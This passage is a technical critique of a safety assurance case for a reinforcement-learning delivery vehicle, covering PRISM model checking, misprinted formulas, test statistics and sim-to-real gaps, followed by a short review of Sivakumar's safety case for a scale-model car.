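| Reached the goal with energy left | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Collided | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |
| Neither (by subtraction) | 32.2% | 33.8% | 34.8% | 33.8% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |

One figure must be a mistake, because 7.56% of 1,000 missions would be 75.6 collisions.

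Imrie and colleagues interpreted both the general tests and the model checking as showing that the vehicle meets its requirements. In the targeted tests, however, it failed the requirements on the goal and the zones. They therefore did not approve the vehicle, and advised returning to the third stage to reconsider the training and test plans. This is a good result for the process, because the verification team deliberately looked for difficult starts and found a weakness that the averages over random starts had hidden.

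About a third of missions ended with neither a collision nor an arrival, which means the vehicle ran out of energy. The training plan may explain this. Training episodes could run for 500 steps, twice as long as the energy supply lasted, and neither the policy's inputs nor its reward included the energy level. Training therefore did little to favor fast routes. Successful missions in the internal tests took only 89 steps on average, so in many of the others the vehicle was probably stuck or going in circles.

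### The checker and the formulas

PRISM's numbers are probably right for the fitted chain. If the chain counts single units of energy, every run ends within 250 steps, so it has none of the long-lasting loops that can make value iteration inaccurate. The paper doesn't state the PRISM version, algorithm or tolerance, but repeating the calculation with interval iteration would show whether the numbers are right.

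A bigger problem is that the printed formulas swap two state numbers. The chain's definition uses 2 for a collision and 3 for reaching the goal, but the formulas use them the other way round. As printed, they require a collision on at least 60% of missions and let the vehicle reach its goal on at most 10%. The reported results would fail both formulas, so the team probably checked the correct ones and made the mistake when writing them up. The printed reward function seems to contain a similar mistake, because it subtracts a negative penalty, which would add 10 points to the reward for a collision. A reviewer would need the PRISM file and the training code to confirm that these are only misprints.

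The formula for unsafe zones defines the expected number of steps the vehicle spends in them before reaching state 2. Neither the goal nor a collision is certain, so this formula could not have produced 17.52 under the convention that expected reward is infinite when the target might never be reached. PRISM's manual page *Reward-based properties* also adopts this convention. The team may have used PRISM's total-reward operator, which adds up the steps over the whole run. This works as long as the states that end a mission add nothing to the total.

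Even a correct average would not show that the requirement is met, because the requirement limits the time spent in the zones in each mission. An average of 17.52 steps is compatible with no violations or with 83% of missions exceeding 20 steps. Some violations seem likely, because if more than about one mission in eight avoids the zones altogether, some of the others must exceed 20 steps to produce that average.

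The verification team could close this gap without running the vehicle again by counting how many of the 5,000 recorded missions exceeded the limit. Alternatively, it could use model checking by adding a counter to the chain and computing P=? [ F unsafe_steps>20 ]. PRISM's manual has a similar example that limits the probability of more than five errors within 100 time units. The counter needs 22 values, so the chain could have up to 22 times as many states. The requirement also needs a maximum permitted probability of exceeding the limit, because 5,000 missions without a violation would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.06% at 95% confidence.

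Counting also has to continue after the energy runs out, which is when both the tests and the chain stop. The vehicle is stranded on a third of missions, and if that happens inside a zone, its goods stay there until somebody fetches it.

### The policy inside the chain

The chain reflects the trained policy only through the frequencies in the recorded missions. This avoids analysing the neural network, but it means that engineers cannot insert a new policy into the chain. If the developers follow the advice to retrain, the verification team has to record another 5,000 missions.

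To show that the recorded policy is the deployed one, the team needs a hash of the weights and a record that DDPG's exploration noise was off in every test and will be off in service. Imrie and colleagues suggest that the developers might later add a shield if integration tests reveal faults. A shield changes the vehicle's behaviour, so the verification team would have to repeat the measurements with it in place.

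### How much the 5,000 missions show

The goal requirement is 60%, and the computed probability is 60.4%. If the 5,000 missions are treated as independent, the 95% interval runs from about 59.0% to 61.8%, so the data do not show at that confidence level that the vehicle meets the requirement. Adding the 1,500 random missions from the other tests raises the lower end only to 59.2%, which is still below 60%. The evidence for the collision requirement is much stronger, because the interval around 5.8% runs from 5.2% to 6.4%, well below the 10% limit.

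If the observed success rate stayed at exactly 60.4%, the lower end of the interval would reach 60% after about 57,400 missions. But the rate in a new sample could easily be lower, so a test of that size would have only an even chance of succeeding. For a 90% chance, the team would need about 157,000 missions, and it should fix the number in advance. That may be feasible in a simulator, but hardly with a physical vehicle. Improving the policy would be more sensible, because a vehicle that reached its goal on 65% of missions would have a 90% chance of passing a test of only about 960 missions.

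If the team fitted the chain simply by counting transitions, the 60.4% from PRISM only repeats the success rate in the recorded missions, by the earlier proof about fitted chains. The same holds for the 5.8% and, if the states separate time inside and outside the zones, for the 17.52. The 500 general tests are independent of the chain, but their similar success rate only shows that two samples from one simulator agree.

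The chain could still be useful for questions that the missions do not answer directly, but its states are probably too coarse for many of them because they record whether the vehicle has reached the goal, but not how far away it is. Suppose the owners want to know what would happen with a smaller battery of 150 units. Starting the chain at that energy level would give the wrong answer. In the recorded missions, every vehicle with 150 units left had already travelled for 100 steps without arriving, which is longer than the average successful mission. The chain would therefore describe vehicles that were having difficulty, not ones setting out with a smaller battery. Adding the distance to the goal would help, and the team could test the new chain by using it to predict the results of missions with a smaller battery before running them.

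All of these figures also depend on the simulator. The example assumes that Safety-Gymnasium, the software that simulates the vehicle, captures its movements and surroundings perfectly. This is reasonable in an illustration, but a real case would have to support it with physical tests. The collision rate could rise by a factor of only 1.7 before exceeding the 10% limit, and He and colleagues saw a much larger increase on their physical robot. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the example with a physical robot, possibly a Husky, after training in simulation. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a review of case studies, lists the same transfer from simulation to hardware as an open problem for a different system, a robot that grasps space debris.

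### Starts near the obstacle

The targeted tests show how much the results depend on where missions begin. An average of 23.48 steps in unsafe zones means that some missions broke the limit of 20. With only 250 missions, the evidence on the other two requirements is weaker. The 95% interval for reaching the goal is about 51% to 64%, so the lower success rate could be due to chance. The interval for collisions is 4.3% to 10.9%, so the vehicle may or may not meet the 10% limit from these starts. About 470 missions with the same collision rate would bring the upper end down to 10%.

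If loading bays are often next to obstacles, these starts could be typical. Developers who cannot improve the policy could exclude such starts from the operating domain and prevent the vehicle from setting off within 0.3 metres of an obstacle. They would then need evidence that the sensors measure this distance accurately. They would also have to test what happens when the vehicle comes this close to an obstacle during a mission.

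The example has no runtime monitor because the process stopped before deployment. In the sixth stage, the researchers would log the sequences of states that lead to collisions or unsafe zones, and look for harmful behavior that the requirements do not cover. For example, the vehicle might have learned to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries the goods.

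Such a log helps with later repairs, but the vehicle also needs a safeguard that acts during the mission. A monitor could easily count steps in unsafe zones and intervene at 15, for example, but choosing what the vehicle should do next is harder. Stopping, the usual safe response, would keep the goods in the zone. The vehicle would need a backup controller that drives it out without hitting the obstacle, and the assurance case would need evidence that this controller works from any position where the monitor may activate it.

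### An earlier case for a physical car

In *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, Sivakumar (2024) applied AMLAS to a controller that other researchers had trained. The controller drives a Quanser QCar, a scale-model car with a laser scanner and cameras, through a crossroads without traffic lights. Up to three other cars cross at the same time, and the controller has no advance information about whether they will drive cautiously or aggressively.

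Sivakumar used only the stages for scoping, safety requirements and deployment, and produced ten artefacts and three safety arguments. Omitting the data, learning and verification stages is understandable for a finished system, but the case has no probabilistic model and no separate verification plan like the one that exposed the delivery vehicle's weakness. The case's advantage is that the controller had run on a physical car, although Sivakumar describes the cited results both as a hardware implementation and as simulation.

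One requirement is that the car avoid collisions with a success rate of at least 96%. The evidence is four scenarios, none of which had a collision. The case uses them both to validate the requirements and to show that the finished car meets them. If each scenario counts as one independent run, four successes are compatible with a collision rate as high as 53% at 95% confidence. The car would have to make 74 representative crossings without a collision to support the 96% requirement at that confidence.
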